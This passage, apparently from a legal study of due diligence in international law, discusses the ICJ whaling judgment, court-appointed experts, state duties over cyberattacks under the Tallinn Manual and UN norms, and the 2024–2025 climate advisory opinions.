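| Minke | 850, plus or minus 10 per cent | 853 in the first season, about 450 a year on average, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin | 50, after two trial seasons with a target of 10 | 18 in total over seven seasons |
| Humpback | 50, after two trial seasons with a target of zero | None |

In the five seasons after the trial period, Japan planned to take 250 fin whales and caught at most eight. Its main ship could not haul larger fin whales aboard. Japan had made a political decision to suspend the humpback hunt at the request of the whaling commission's chair. It blamed the low minke catches on a fire on the ship and on sabotage by the campaign group Sea Shepherd. The judges accepted that sabotage may have played a part, but noted that the minke catch had already fallen to 505 and 551 in the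 two seasons before the incidents Japan cited.

Japan did not change its aims or targets in response. It told the Court that smaller catches could still give useful results over a longer period or with less accuracy. This hurt its case, because if about 450 whales a year were enough, it was hard to see why the plan called for 850.

The timing raised further doubts, because Japan launched JARPA II about a year before the commission's Scientific Committee held its final review of JARPA. Japan took 853 minke whales in a supposed trial season, when it could have stayed within the old maximum of 440. The programme also had no end date, and the Court thought a time frame with intermediate targets would have been more appropriate.

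By the time of the judgment, JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minke whales. Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers. One used data from seven whales and the other from two, and neither addressed the programme's aims. Japan's evidence of cooperation with other Japanese institutes concerned the earlier programme, JARPA.

By twelve votes to four, the Court held that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research and that Japan had breached the moratorium. It ordered Japan to revoke them and grant no more under JARPA II.

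### Review without a definition of science

The Court could reach this result because nearly all of its findings were about whether Japan's own calculations, catches and explanations were consistent with its aims, which the Court took as given. Suppose the government that licensed the pesticide plant on the border claims that its gas sensors will warn the neighbouring town in time. A court can see that the government's engineers asked for forty sensors and the ministry paid for fifteen, even if it has no theory of how gas spreads. A court could review the design of tests on AI models in the same way.

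The method is weak when a state can choose its own aims. If Japan's only stated aim had been to collect ear plugs from 850 whales a year, its design would have fitted that aim perfectly. The requirement that a programme involve scientific research excludes some sham aims, but the Court applied it loosely. The problem is smaller in due diligence cases because the law sets the aim, so a state with a duty to prevent significant harm can't satisfy it by pursuing something easier.

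In his dissenting opinion, Judge Yusuf (2014) objected that the reasonableness standard came from outside the treaty. In his view, the Court should have applied Article VIII, together with the commission's guidelines and its procedure for reviewing permits. He also thought the judges should have read Article VIII in light of how later amendments had affected the convention's object and purpose. Judge Owada, who also dissented, would have presumed Japan's good faith and required Australia to prove the programme unreasonable. Judges Abraham and Bennouna voted with them.

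The words "for purposes of" in Article VIII require some connection between the killing and the research, and a court needs a way to test that connection, even though the article does not use the word "reasonable". Japan had also accepted a test of objective reasonableness. Owada's point about proof is stronger, because a state that accuses another of a breach normally has to prove it. But Japan was relying on an exception, and it held nearly all the information about how its scientists had chosen the numbers.

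Judge Sebutinde voted with the majority on the permits, but she thought scientists were better suited than lawyers to decide whether the programme was scientific, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *On the science coloured glasses of the ICJ*. The majority came close to her view when it refused to define science.

The judgment did not settle whether Japan could hunt whales for research under a better plan. In 2015 Japan began a new programme with a yearly target of 333 minke whales and a fuller scientific justification. It also excluded disputes about living marine resources from its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, so Australia could not easily bring a second case. The Antarctic hunt ended only in 2019, when Japan left the convention and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. A court that reviews whether a research design is reasonable can expose a badly justified one,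 but a determined government can respond with a better-justified design.

### Experts chosen by the court

Cross-examination works best when each side can afford good experts and the dispute concerns the reasoning behind a decision. It is less useful when both sides' witnesses are competent but disagree. A court can then appoint its own experts. The ICJ did this in the *Corfu Channel* case, when it asked three naval officers whether lookouts on the Albanian coast could have seen the minelaying. In 1984 it appointed an expert to help draw the maritime boundary between Canada and the United States in the Gulf of Maine. Al-Khasawneh and Simma also pointed to WTO panels, which have regularly consulted scientists in disputes over hormones in beef and genetically modified crops.

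They contrasted this with the use of what they called *experts fantômes*, or phantom experts. Sir Robert Jennings, a former president of the Court, had written that the Court often employed cartographers, hydrographers and other specialists without telling the parties. Parties cannot correct mistakes in advice they have never seen. The two judges thought the practice might be pardonable on minor technical points but not where the science was central to the case.

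In a thesis on the Court's use of experts, Lima finds that its procedures improved steadily from *Pulp Mills* through the whaling case to a later dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. In that dispute, the Court appointed two experts to examine the coast near the mouth of the San Juan River.

The reparations phase of *Armed Activities*, between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, shows how far such experts can help. In 2020 the Court appointed four experts to assess the loss of life, the damage to property and the plunder of natural resources during Uganda's military operations in Congo. Uganda objected that this would relieve Congo of having to prove its own claim. In 2022 the judges found that they could not estimate even roughly, from Congo's documents or the experts' reports, how many deaths Uganda owed compensation for. They awarded a lump sum of $225 million for harm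 to people. The experts were more useful on the looted minerals and other resources, for which the Court awarded $60 million.

The difference was mainly in what evidence had survived. An expert can estimate the value of exported gold from prices and production figures, but cannot reconstruct death records that nobody kept. An expert also cannot decide the legal question of which losses Uganda's unlawful conduct had caused.

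### Site visits and the burden of proof

Judges can also visit the site of a dispute. In April 1997 the Court visited the dams on the Danube, five months before it gave judgment in the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case. A visit helps judges understand maps and engineering plans, and it can settle a simple physical fact. The experts in the San Juan dispute visited the coast twice and reported that a channel that had once linked the river to a lagoon no longer existed. But a visit shows the site only on that day, and nobody can see dioxin in a river or a falling pregnancy rate among whales.

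If the facts remain uncertain, the burden of proof determines who loses. In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina bore the burden. In the whaling case, the Court expected Japan to explain its sample sizes, and Japan's failure to do so counted heavily against it. The burden lets a court decide a case without establishing the disputed facts, such as whether the pulp mill was harmful.

Who has to prove what also affects what states do beforehand. The government that licensed the pesticide plant has a reason to keep few records if the neighbour must prove everything, but a reason to assess the danger and keep the assessment if it must explain how it did so. In due diligence cases, it would be sensible for the claimant to prove there was a serious risk and for the state that controlled the activity to explain what it did about it. The Court has not adopted this as a general rule.

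### The meeting with climate scientists

In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the ICJ for an advisory opinion on states' obligations concerning climate change. On 26 November 2024, shortly before the hearings, the judges met past and present report authors from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. According to the IPCC, its chair, Jim Skea, led the group. According to the ICJ's *The Court meets with scientists of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2024), the meeting was meant to "enhance the Court's understanding" of the panel's key findings.

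The Court announced the meeting publicly, which was better than consulting phantom experts. But it was a briefing, not a hearing, so states could not cross-examine the scientists. That mattered less than it would have in *Pulp Mills*, because the panel's findings were already public, governments had approved its summaries line by line, and few states disputed the main conclusions. Völkerrechtsblog reports that all the judges accepted climate science in general, though they differed somewhat in their approach to it.

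A briefing of this kind suits a question on which a recognised body has already assessed the research. It would be a poor way to decide whether one country's emission cuts were adequate, or whether a power station had damaged a neighbour's crops. The state concerned would be entitled to test that evidence, and the IPCC doesn't usually assess individual states or power stations.

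## Due diligence in cyberspace since 2013

Courts developed due diligence in disputes over ships, rivers and mines. They have had almost no occasion to apply it to cyberattacks, so governments have debated its application to them in position papers and at the UN. In 2013 a UN group of government experts agreed that international law applies to the use of information and communications technologies (ICTs), as Kastelic recounts in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (2026). The agreement left open whether a government must stop private hackers in its country from attacking other countries, and states still disagree.

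### A duty tied to territory

Under the *Corfu Channel* formula, a state may not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of others. The formula works best when harm comes from one place, as it did at the Trail smelter. A cyberattack may involve a programmer in one country, a rented server in a second, hijacked home computers in twenty more and a victim somewhere else. Most of those governments will know nothing about it. The traffic also passes through other countries, and UNIDIR's *Due diligence in cyberspace* (2026) lists the role of these transit states among the disputed questions.

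Proving who is responsible for a cyberattack is also hard. Investigators may trace an attack to a machine without learning who controlled it, and a gang's presence in a country does not show that the government directs it. In May 2021 criminals attacked the American oil pipeline company Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. According to *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023), President Biden said there was evidence that the gang was based in Russia, but none that the Russian government was behind the attack. He said the Russian authorities still had "some responsibility to deal with this". His position resembles the claim against Iran for the first phase of the Tehran hostage crisis.

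A government could discover more attacks by watching all the traffic on its networks, but this would mean inspecting its people's private communications. Authoritarian governments could use a legal duty to monitor as an excuse for such surveillance. States therefore mostly agree that no state has to monitor everything, whether they consider cyber due diligence binding or doubt that it is.

### Rules 6 and 7 of the Tallinn Manual

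The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) sets out the law on cyber operations as independent experts understood it. A NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia invited the experts to write it, but it is neither a treaty nor NATO policy. The manual treats due diligence as binding and describes it in two rules.

Rule 6 covers cyber operations that affect another state's rights and have "serious adverse consequences" for it. Shutting down a power grid would meet this threshold, but briefly defacing a tourist board's website would not. The experts borrowed the threshold by analogy from environmental law, though it seems higher than the "significant" harm of the 2001 articles. They conceded that the law on the threshold was unsettled, and some preferred "significant" or "substantial".

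The experts also held that constructive knowledge is enough, so a state can be in breach if it did not know of the operation but should have. Norway explains in its own position that constructive knowledge is easier to establish when attackers use well-known, easily detected malware than when they use something sophisticated and new.

Rule 7 requires the state to take all feasible measures to end the operation. The majority rejected a general duty to prevent future attacks, and so saw no need for states to monitor their networks. This duty is much narrower than the one in the 2001 articles, which requires a state to look for dangerous activities before they cause harm.

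A state can be at fault for what it should have known, even with no duty to look for it, if "should have known" depends on information already within the state's reach. If a security company publishes a list of forty servers that a known gang is using in a country, and the responsible ministry never reads it, the ministry should have known about the servers. The ministry would have a good defence if the gang had instead used an unfamiliar tool for two days without anyone noticing.

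*Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* describes other scholars' stricter view that a state owes continuing vigilance, including criminal laws against hacking, a central cybersecurity office and some monitoring.

### UN norm 13(c)

In 2015 another UN expert group agreed on eleven voluntary norms. Under norm 13(c), states should not knowingly let others use their territory to commit internationally wrongful acts with ICTs. The UN General Assembly called on its members to be guided by the group's report.

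According to the United Nations expert report of 2021, the norm applies when a state is aware, or is notified in good faith, that an internationally wrongful act using ICT is coming from its territory or passing through it. The state should then take "appropriate and reasonably available and feasible steps" to detect, investigate and address the act. These steps need only be reasonable and within the state's capacity, and a state that lacks the capacity may consider asking other governments or private companies for help. States are not expected to monitor all ICT activity in their territory, and receiving a notice does not make a state responsible for the act.

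The norm refers only to awareness and notice, so it is less demanding about knowledge than the Tallinn rules, but it sets no threshold of serious harm. Its wording also does not clearly cover criminals, because strictly speaking only states can commit "internationally wrongful acts". Norm 13(h) partly fills this gap by asking states to respond to appropriate requests to reduce malicious activity from their territory against another state's critical infrastructure, whoever is behind it.

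### Who considers the duty binding

France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland have stated that the duty is binding, according to *Due diligence*, a page of national positions collected by the CCDCOE in Estonia. The African Union took the same view in a common position in 2024. These governments mostly derive the duty from a state's sovereignty over its territory, as Huber did in 1928. Estonia adds that without the duty, victims would be defenceless when nobody can prove which state is responsible for an attack.

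If the duty is binding, a victim state may respond to a breach with countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts used to make another state comply with its obligations. Switzerland and Denmark expressly accept countermeasures in response to a lack of due diligence. France accepts that they may be justified, but denies that a lack of due diligence alone would permit the use of force.

Britain replies that states chose to call the norm non-binding, and that this indicates there is not yet enough state practice to establish a customary rule. The United States says it has identified neither the necessary state practice nor evidence that states accept it as law. New Zealand is not yet convinced, and would in any case limit the duty to attacks that a state actually knows about. Canada is still studying the question, and Singapore wants more clarity about what the duty would require.

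Israel has given the fullest explanation of its doubts. It points out that a government usually controls or at least oversees a polluting power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. National computer emergency response teams exchange warnings and help one another, but Israel regards this as voluntary cooperation that does not show a belief in a legal duty.

A weakness of the British argument is that a voluntary norm can exist alongside a binding rule on the same subject. Canada has said that the 2015 agreement does not rule out such a rule. The doubters have a stronger case against the general rule itself. Albania conceded the principle in *Corfu Channel*, so nobody argued about it, and in 2007 the ICJ declined to say whether a general duty of prevention exists outside particular fields. In *Cyber Operations and the Status of Due Diligence Obligations in International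 Law*, Kenny (2023) argues that diligence obligations always depend on specific primary rules. The *Corfu Channel* formula is the best candidate for such a rule in cyberspace. It gives reasonable support to a duty to act against a serious attack that the government knows about, but very little to a duty to search for attacks.

The two camps disagree less about what states should do than about what the law requires. The United States does not accept a general obligation of due diligence, but it says that a state notified of harmful activity "must take reasonable steps" to address it. States that favour mandatory language also disagree about which harms it should cover. China would forbid states to allow ICT activities that undermine another country's "national security or interests", which could include a website run by exiled critics. Most European positions refer instead to another state's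 legal rights and require significant or serious harm.

### The UN talks from 2021 to 2026

From 2021 to 2025, a working group open to all UN members discussed cybersecurity. *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026) counts 3,210 statements by states over the group's eleven sessions and reports that governments still disagreed about due diligence at the end. The group worked by consensus, so it could record only what every government would accept.

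The United Nations' *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025) repeats norm 13(c) and welcomes further discussion of it. Its chapter on international law mentions due diligence only as a topic on which states expressed views, without prejudice to their positions. WiredGov's *UN Norms* (2026) concludes that the document "broke little new ground".

The group made more practical progress on communication. In May 2024 it launched a worldwide directory of contact points, and UN officials test every six months whether the contacts respond. The directory matters for due diligence because a victim that can reach the right official can also prove when the other government learned of an attack.

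A permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, replaces the working group in 2026. According to Kastelic, it will discuss how to carry out the eleven norms and whether to add others. Most states that spoke on the subject wanted to focus on the existing norms, while a smaller group including Russia and Iran pressed for new or binding rules.

In June 2026 UNIDIR still listed four questions about cyber due diligence as open: its legal status, the conduct it requires, the knowledge it requires and the threshold of harm. The Tallinn experts had dealt with the same questions nine years earlier. UNIDIR also organised an event in Geneva for 2 July, with Ridings on the programme, to bring together cyber diplomats and members of the International Law Commission.

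### An attack on a hospital

Suppose state A tells state B that a server in B is controlling malicious software in a hospital in A. The software is locking patient records ward by ward. A sends the server's address and an extract from the hospital's logs. The server belongs to a private hosting company, and B's government did not know about the server before A's message.

Neither the Tallinn rules nor the UN norms set deadlines in hours. The times below are one reasonable reading of what they require.

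| Time after the notice | B has strong capacity | B has weak capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 hour | Acknowledges the notice, confirms the server's location and finds the hosting company | Acknowledges the notice and looks for someone who can reach the company |
| Within 6 hours | Gets the company to disconnect the server and preserve its data | Asks the company to disconnect it, tells A what B cannot do itself and seeks help |
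| Within 24 hours | Checks that the attack from B has stopped and looks for linked servers named in the data | Works with whoever has offered help and tells A whether the server is still running |
| Within 72 hours | Traces who rented the server and shares the results with A | Gives A the company's records, as far as the law allows |

B has no specific duty regarding this server before the notice arrives, unless it should already have known of the attack. But Austria holds that every state must have a minimum of government infrastructure for dealing with such incidents. On that view, B is already at fault if it has nobody to read the message. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* suggests that a basic response team could be a few officials whose contact details other states have, which even a poor government can usually afford.

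Acknowledging the notice takes almost no effort, and under the UN commentary it does not mean that B agrees with A's account. Norm 13(h) applies even if the attackers are ordinary criminals, because the 2021 UN report treats health care as critical infrastructure.

The measures should also be proportionate. If 300 other businesses use the same server, B should have the company close only the attackers' account, provided this is as quick as switching off the whole machine.

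The hosting company may refuse to act, and B may have no law with which to compel it. Under the UN commentary, a state's steps should be "consistent with international and domestic law", so B could cite this gap in its powers as an excuse under the norm. The *Alabama* arbitrators rejected much the same excuse from Britain. If due diligence is binding, B should give itself the power to disconnect a server in an emergency. It can hardly pass a law overnight, but it would have a much weaker defence if the same thing happened two years later.

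If B takes these steps, it has not breached an obligation of conduct, even if the hospital still loses its records. A well-equipped B that left the message unread until Monday would probably have breached it. Austria gives a similar example of a breach, in which a state receives notice of a ransomware attack on another country's foreign ministry and refuses to investigate.

Now suppose that the gang turns out to live in B, and on the fourth day it rents another server there. The Tallinn majority would not require B to search its networks for the new server. Ireland would require B to take reasonable preventive measures, because B now knows of an identifiable risk from people in its jurisdiction. The Irish view makes more sense here, because B can question the suspects and warn hosting companies about the gang's payment details without reading anyone else's traffic.

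### Why pollution was easier

Those who resist cyber due diligence object more to making it law while its content is so uncertain than to having a standard that changes. Austria expressly says that the standard may change with new technology or new assessments of risk, and Switzerland calls it variable. Even the voluntary norm becomes more demanding as detection tools become cheaper, because more steps are then "reasonably available". In 2025 the working group noted that AI models had made malicious activity easier, a change in risk that would also call for more care.

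Pollution treaties reduced that uncertainty by having bodies such as the OSPAR Commission update the standard. No comparable body decides what a diligent government must do about a malicious server. The victim state would have to judge for itself whether the other state had done enough, and might take countermeasures within days based on that judgement. A government can reasonably worry about this even if it intends to cooperate.

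Israel's contrast with a power plant is only partly convincing, since most factories are private too and a state can regulate hosting companies much as it regulates factories. The greater difference is that a factory needs a permit before it is built, so officials can assess the danger first, whereas anyone can rent a server in a few minutes.

Better supervision of a factory also rarely threatens privacy, because a chimney sensor measures only smoke. Some scholars argue that governments can scan networks for suspicious patterns without spying on people, but *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* expresses doubt that scanning and spying are so clearly distinct in practice.

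Secrecy is another obstacle. Leaked documents suggest that governments have often known about malicious activity but chosen not to act, because acting could have revealed what their intelligence services could see. Under a binding duty, that choice could be a breach whenever it allowed serious harm to another country. The duty would require the most from states with strong intelligence services, because they know more and can do more. This may help explain why the United States, Britain and Israel have doubts about the duty, although France and the Netherlands also have capable services and accept it.

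## The climate advisory opinions of 2024 and 2025

The disputes over the Trail smelter and the Uruguayan pulp mill each involved one identifiable source of pollution and one neighbouring country. Greenhouse gases come from every country, mix in the atmosphere and do much of their damage decades later, so it was unclear how far a duty of care could apply to them. Between May 2024 and July 2025, three international courts held that states must use due diligence to limit these emissions. All three relied on reports by the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, as the best available science.

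### Who asked, and what

In 2021 a group of small island states set up a commission on climate change and international law, with the power to ask the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) for advice. The commission made the first of the climate requests in December 2022, asking what the parties to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea must do to prevent marine pollution from greenhouse gases and protect the sea from climate change (ITLOS, *Request for an Advisory Opinion*, 2024). The Tribunal answered on 21 May 2024, and its judges were unanimous (Cheigh, *Understanding Stringent Due Diligence in the ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, 2024).

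In January 2023, Chile and Colombia asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights what the climate emergency requires of states that must protect rights such as life, health and access to information, particularly for children, Indigenous peoples and other vulnerable groups. Verfassungsblog's *Climate Change and the Environment at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* describes both countries as already suffering droughts, floods and wildfires. The court adopted its opinion, OC-32/25, on 29 May 2025 and published it on 3 July. It had received more than 260 written submissions, according to the court's *After the Most Participative Process in Its History, the Inter-American Court* (2025).

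The UN General Assembly asked the ICJ in March 2023 what international law obliges states to do to protect the climate, and what legal consequences follow if they cause significant harm to it. The request followed a campaign that Pacific law students started and Vanuatu led. The judges answered unanimously on 23 July 2025.

### "Stringent" diligence at sea

The law of the sea convention does not mention climate change, but the Tribunal held that greenhouse gas emissions fall within the convention's definition of marine pollution. Under Article 194, states must therefore take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control them. In paragraphs 233 to 238, the Tribunal rejected some participants' argument that this was an obligation of result, since private businesses produce most of the emissions and it would be unreasonable to blame a diligent state simply because pollution occurred.

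The care a state owes depends on scientific knowledge, the available technology, international standards, the risk and the urgency. In paragraph 241 the Tribunal applied these factors to climate change and concluded that the standard had to be "stringent", because the IPCC had shown that the harm was foreseeable and severe.

This applies the rule that greater risk calls for greater care, which goes back to the *Alabama* award, rather than creating a new category of duty. Some participants had wanted a standard above best efforts, but the Tribunal kept best efforts and said that the efforts must be great. It added in paragraph 257 that a duty of due diligence does not depend largely on a state's discretion, and that its content "should be determined objectively".

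The Tribunal also said the standard can be even stricter for pollution that reaches other countries. This distinction makes sense for an oil spill, which may or may not cross a border, but it is harder to apply to carbon dioxide, because every tonne spreads around the world.

Several governments argued that a state meets its duties at sea by complying with the 2015 Paris Agreement. The Tribunal rejected this argument because the two treaties contain separate obligations. It used the Paris goal of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees as one guide to which measures are necessary, but did not calculate how much any country must cut its emissions.

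### "Enhanced" diligence for human rights

The Inter-American Court started from states' duty to guarantee human rights, so a government can breach that duty by failing its own people as well as those abroad. In paragraphs 231 to 237 of its opinion, the court called for "enhanced" due diligence. Verfassungsblog's *Enhanced Due Diligence* (2025) explains that how strict this standard is depends on the risk, the vulnerability of the people affected, and the state of scientific and technological knowledge.

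The official summary, Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Advisory Opinion AO-32/25* (2025), lists what this includes:

- assessing the risks thoroughly
- taking ambitious measures to avoid the worst climate scenarios
- using the best available science
- making sure that climate policies respect human rights and do not create new vulnerabilities
- monitoring the effects of those policies permanently
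- respecting rights to information, participation and justice
- acting transparently and accounting for the results
- regulating and supervising companies' own due diligence
- cooperating more closely with other states, including on technology and finance

Celorio (2025), in *Advisory Opinion 32/25 on the Climate Emergency and Human Rights*, says that the court made history with this standard. The judges based it on their earlier case law, and the idea that care should grow with the danger was familiar. The procedural items are more novel. If a government adopted an excellent flood plan but kept the flood maps secret from the people who live on the plain, it might satisfy a neighbouring state but would not meet the Inter-American standard.

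According to Verfassungsblog, ignoring or manipulating scientific findings breaches the duty of diligence, which could make climate denial a human rights violation. However, a minister would probably not breach the duty merely by doubting the IPCC in a speech, but may well breach it by cancelling a flood-warning system because of those doubts.

The judges were unanimous on the duty to guarantee rights, which includes enhanced diligence, according to the news site Noticias del 6. IGSD's *Highlights Interamerican Court of Human Rights Advisory Opinion on Climate Emergency* (2025) records a six-to-one vote on states' duties to regulate and monitor emissions and to require climate impact assessments.

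### The elements in the ICJ's opinion

The ICJ addressed the customary duty of prevention, which binds states whether or not they have joined a climate treaty. It first had to account for the fact that no single country causes climate change. In *Pulp Mills*, it had given weight to the mill's insignificant share of the river's phosphorus. In paragraphs 276 to 279 of the climate opinion, it held that individually minor emissions can together create a risk of significant harm, and that every state contributing to that risk has a duty to act.

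The Court then set out what due diligence involves. The table follows the order of the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on the obligations* (2025).

| Element | What a state must do |
|---|---|
| Appropriate measures (paragraphs 281–282) | Make and enforce rules for public and private operators that aim at deep, rapid and sustained emission cuts |
| Scientific and technological information (283–286) | Seek the science it needs to judge the danger, share technical knowledge and use readily available technology |
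| International rules and standards (287–289) | Take current standards into consideration, including some that are not binding |
| Capabilities (290–292) | Use the means it has, and do more as those means grow |
| Precaution (293–294) | Act on plausible signs of risk without waiting for full proof |
| Risk assessment (295–298) | Assess the risks from emissions, and make a specific study of particularly significant projects |
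| Notification and consultation (299) | Inform and consult other states where this is necessary to decide how to prevent a risk of significant harm |

Adaptation, such as building sea walls, also counts as an appropriate measure because it reduces the risk of harm. The Court said in paragraph 427 that a state may be committing a wrongful act if it fails to take appropriate action on fossil fuel production, consumption, exploration licences or subsidies. Verfassungsblog's *Doing the Utmost* (2025) points out that the state is then responsible for its own failure to regulate, so there is no need to attribute an oil company's conduct to the state.

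The judges adopted the seabed chamber's 2011 formula on precaution. They also quoted the Rio Declaration's conditions on serious damage and cost, which the chamber had left out of its key paragraph. The basic link between emissions and warming is well established, so precaution matters more for dangers such as the collapse of an ice sheet, where scientists cannot say exactly how much warming would trigger it.

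The ICJ's passage on notification is broader than the San Juan judgment of 2015, which concerned works beside a shared river. The ICJ considers notice particularly warranted when a state's actions significantly affect collective efforts on climate change. It gives the example of a change in policy on exploiting resources linked to greenhouse gases, which could include a decision to open a large new oilfield.

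In paragraph 300 the Court accepted that applying these elements may be complex because the standard varies and evolves, but it held that whether a risk exists and how an element applies should be determined objectively. A government therefore does not meet the standard merely by sincerely believing that it has done enough.

### How the duty keeps up with knowledge

In paragraph 280, the Court cited its 1997 Danube judgment and said that the content of due diligence may evolve over time. The paragraphs that follow identify several causes of change, each with its own problems.

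Paragraph 283 requires a state to "actively pursue the scientific information" it needs to assess how likely and serious the harm is. This goes further than the International Law Commission's 2001 advice to keep abreast of developments. The IPCC already supplies the general science, so the duty matters most for local facts. If nobody has measured how much methane leaks from a country's gas pipelines, its government should not wait for a foreign university to do it.

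The same paragraph makes an exception for a state that lacks the capacity to obtain scientific information and act on it properly. Such a state may not be at fault for failing to take preventive measures. The exception protects a poor country with no climate scientists, but it should not extend to a rich country that lacks information because it closed its own research institute.

In paragraph 284, the Court says that diligence may become more demanding with new scientific or technological knowledge. It described IPCC reports as authoritative restatements of the best available science "at the time of their publication". That qualification matters because the IPCC publishes full assessments only every five to eight years. If researchers establish in the meantime that a common refrigerant is far more harmful than anyone thought, a diligent state should not need to wait for the next report.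 But a single surprising paper would not displace an assessment that hundreds of scientists have reviewed.

Technology can also raise the standard when the science has not changed. Under paragraph 286, states should use readily available technologies that can address a risk, although cost may be crucial in deciding how much to expect of them. They must show prudence and caution with technologies that create their own risks. ITLOS raised this concern about marine geoengineering (large-scale intervention in the ocean to counter climate change), which would breach the convention if it merely turned one kind of pollution into another.

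The rule on standards in paragraph 287 is more open to objection. The Court held that current standards may arise from non-binding norms, including recommended technical practices and some decisions of the conferences of the parties (COPs) to the climate treaties. A government might object that it accepted a text only because it was not binding. But as in the Danube case, the state need only take such a standard into consideration. ITLOS interpreted a similar phrase in the law of the sea convention as requiring states to give such standards due consideration in good faith, but not to copy them into their laws.

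According to Verfassungsblog, the ICJ limits this role to COP decisions that have become customary law. The United Nations text does not seem to support this narrow reading. Paragraph 287 treats COP decisions as a possible source of standards, while paragraph 288 says they may *also* help to identify custom. On the wider reading, a technical recommendation can be evidence of what a careful state would do even if it has never become law.

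Under paragraph 292 of the Court's opinion, the standard also rises as a state's economy and capacity grow, and limited means cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption. The climate treaties' principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities" requires all states to act and richer ones to do more, but the Court declined to sort states into fixed groups of developed and developing countries. A country that was poor when the UN climate convention opened for signature in 1992 therefore cannot rely on that status after thirty years of rapid growth.

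The seabed opinion was stricter with poor sponsors of mining, but sponsorship is optional and using energy is not.

Finally, in paragraph 297 the judges treated the duty to make an environmental impact assessment as one expression of "a more general rule requiring the assessment of risks to the environment". The general rule lets the method of assessment depend on the nature of the risk. The usual assessment suits a single project with a known site better than a danger that comes from millions of cars and boilers, so a state may assess such a danger through general procedures that cover many activities at once. It must still require a specific study of particularly significant projects, which may have to include their downstream effects, such as the emissions when customers burn the oil from a new field.

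### One state in 2015 and 2025

Suppose a middle-income state emitted 100 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in both 2010 and 2019. In 2015 its officials could consult the IPCC's 2014 assessment. By 2025 they also had the IPCC's 2018 report on warming of 1.5 degrees and its 2023 synthesis. The table applies the IPCC's global figures to this state as if it had to cut emissions at the global average rate, though none of the three courts required this.

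| Report and warming limit | Cut by 2050 | Emissions left in 2050 (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 report, 2 degrees | 40–70 per cent | 30–60 |
| 2023 report, 2 degrees | 64 per cent | 36 |
| 2023 report, 1.5 degrees | 84 per cent | 16 |

The figures for 2 degrees barely changed, so most of the tightening came from the move to 1.5 degrees, which was partly a political choice. Governments named 1.5 degrees in the Paris Agreement as a limit to aim for, and committed to it more firmly after the 2018 report showed how much worse the damage would be at 2 degrees. A state that joined the agreement can't object that others imposed the goal on it. A state that stayed outside has a better argument against the goal, but it still has to respond to the evidence of harm.

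That evidence also became more alarming. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights cites the IPCC's 2023 finding that the risk of passing tipping points becomes high between 1.5 and 2.5 degrees of warming. Past a tipping point, a system such as an ice sheet may change abruptly and not recover. The court also cites the panel's 2018 warning that even 1.5 degrees is not "safe" for most nations.

In 2015 the state's officials might have defended a new coal power station by saying that solar power was too expensive. According to the IPCC, the unit cost of solar energy fell by 85 per cent between 2010 and 2019. By 2025 the same officials would need a much better reason, such as a grid that could not yet cope with solar power. If average incomes had risen from 6,000 to 10,000 dollars by then, they would also find it harder to cite poverty as a reason.

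The state's own delay adds to the burden. The average path for 1.5 degrees requires a cut of 43 per cent between 2019 and 2030, which would take this state from 100 million tonnes to 57 million. Had it started in 2019, it could have done this by cutting about 3.9 million tonnes a year. If its emissions are still at 100 million in 2025, it has to cut 8.6 million a year.

As with the chemical works of 1950, a decision that was reasonable in 2015 does not become wrongful in retrospect. But the state must now reconsider how long the coal station runs and what equipment it uses.

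### Climate pledges as duties of conduct

Every five years, each party to the Paris Agreement submits a climate pledge, which the treaty calls a nationally determined contribution. The ICJ held that submitting and maintaining a pledge is an obligation of result, so a state that submits nothing is in breach. It treated the pledge's content and the efforts to carry it out as matters of due diligence, although some governments had considered the content entirely their own choice.

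A state has limited discretion over the content of its pledges. Under paragraphs 240 to 249, each pledge must be more demanding than the last, reflect the state's highest possible ambition and be able to contribute adequately to the temperature goal. The state doesn't have to meet its target, but it must take measures that are reasonably capable of meeting it, including measures on private companies.

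Suppose a state has pledged a 20 per cent cut, and its energy ministry then finds that 35 per cent is affordable. If its next pledge is 22 per cent, it has made progress but could hardly call this its highest possible ambition. A court could reach that conclusion as in the whaling judgment, by comparing the pledge with the state's own study and asking the state to explain the difference. If the state instead pledges 35 per cent and passes and enforces suitable laws, but achieves only 31 per cent, it has probably met its obligation.

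A court would find it much harder to say what the right pledge is. The Court held that all the pledges together must be capable of meeting the temperature goal, but it did not divide the effort among states. If five countries with equal emissions need a combined cut of 40 per cent and each pledges 30, the total is too small. The opinion does not settle which of them must pledge more, although the richest would find it hardest to justify not doing so.

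Legal review may also tempt governments to promise less, so that they have less to carry out. The requirement of highest possible ambition is meant to prevent this, but it works only if outsiders can find out what a government could have done.

According to paragraph 314, a state that complies fully and in good faith with the climate treaties, as the Court interprets them, is likely to have substantially met its customary duties too. A state outside the treaties can meet those duties by cooperating in an equivalent way. If it does not, it bears the full burden of showing that its policies satisfy custom. This matters for the United States, which left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026.

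### Causation and enforcement

Critics can fairly object that the courts called diligence stringent and objective without explaining how a judge would measure it. Two careful judges weighing the seven elements could reach different conclusions about the same country. Determining diligence objectively prevents a state from being the final judge of its own conduct, but it does not remove this difficulty. The elements are most useful for identifying plain failures, such as when a government has assessed nothing, enforces nothing or subsidises new coal mines without giving reasons.

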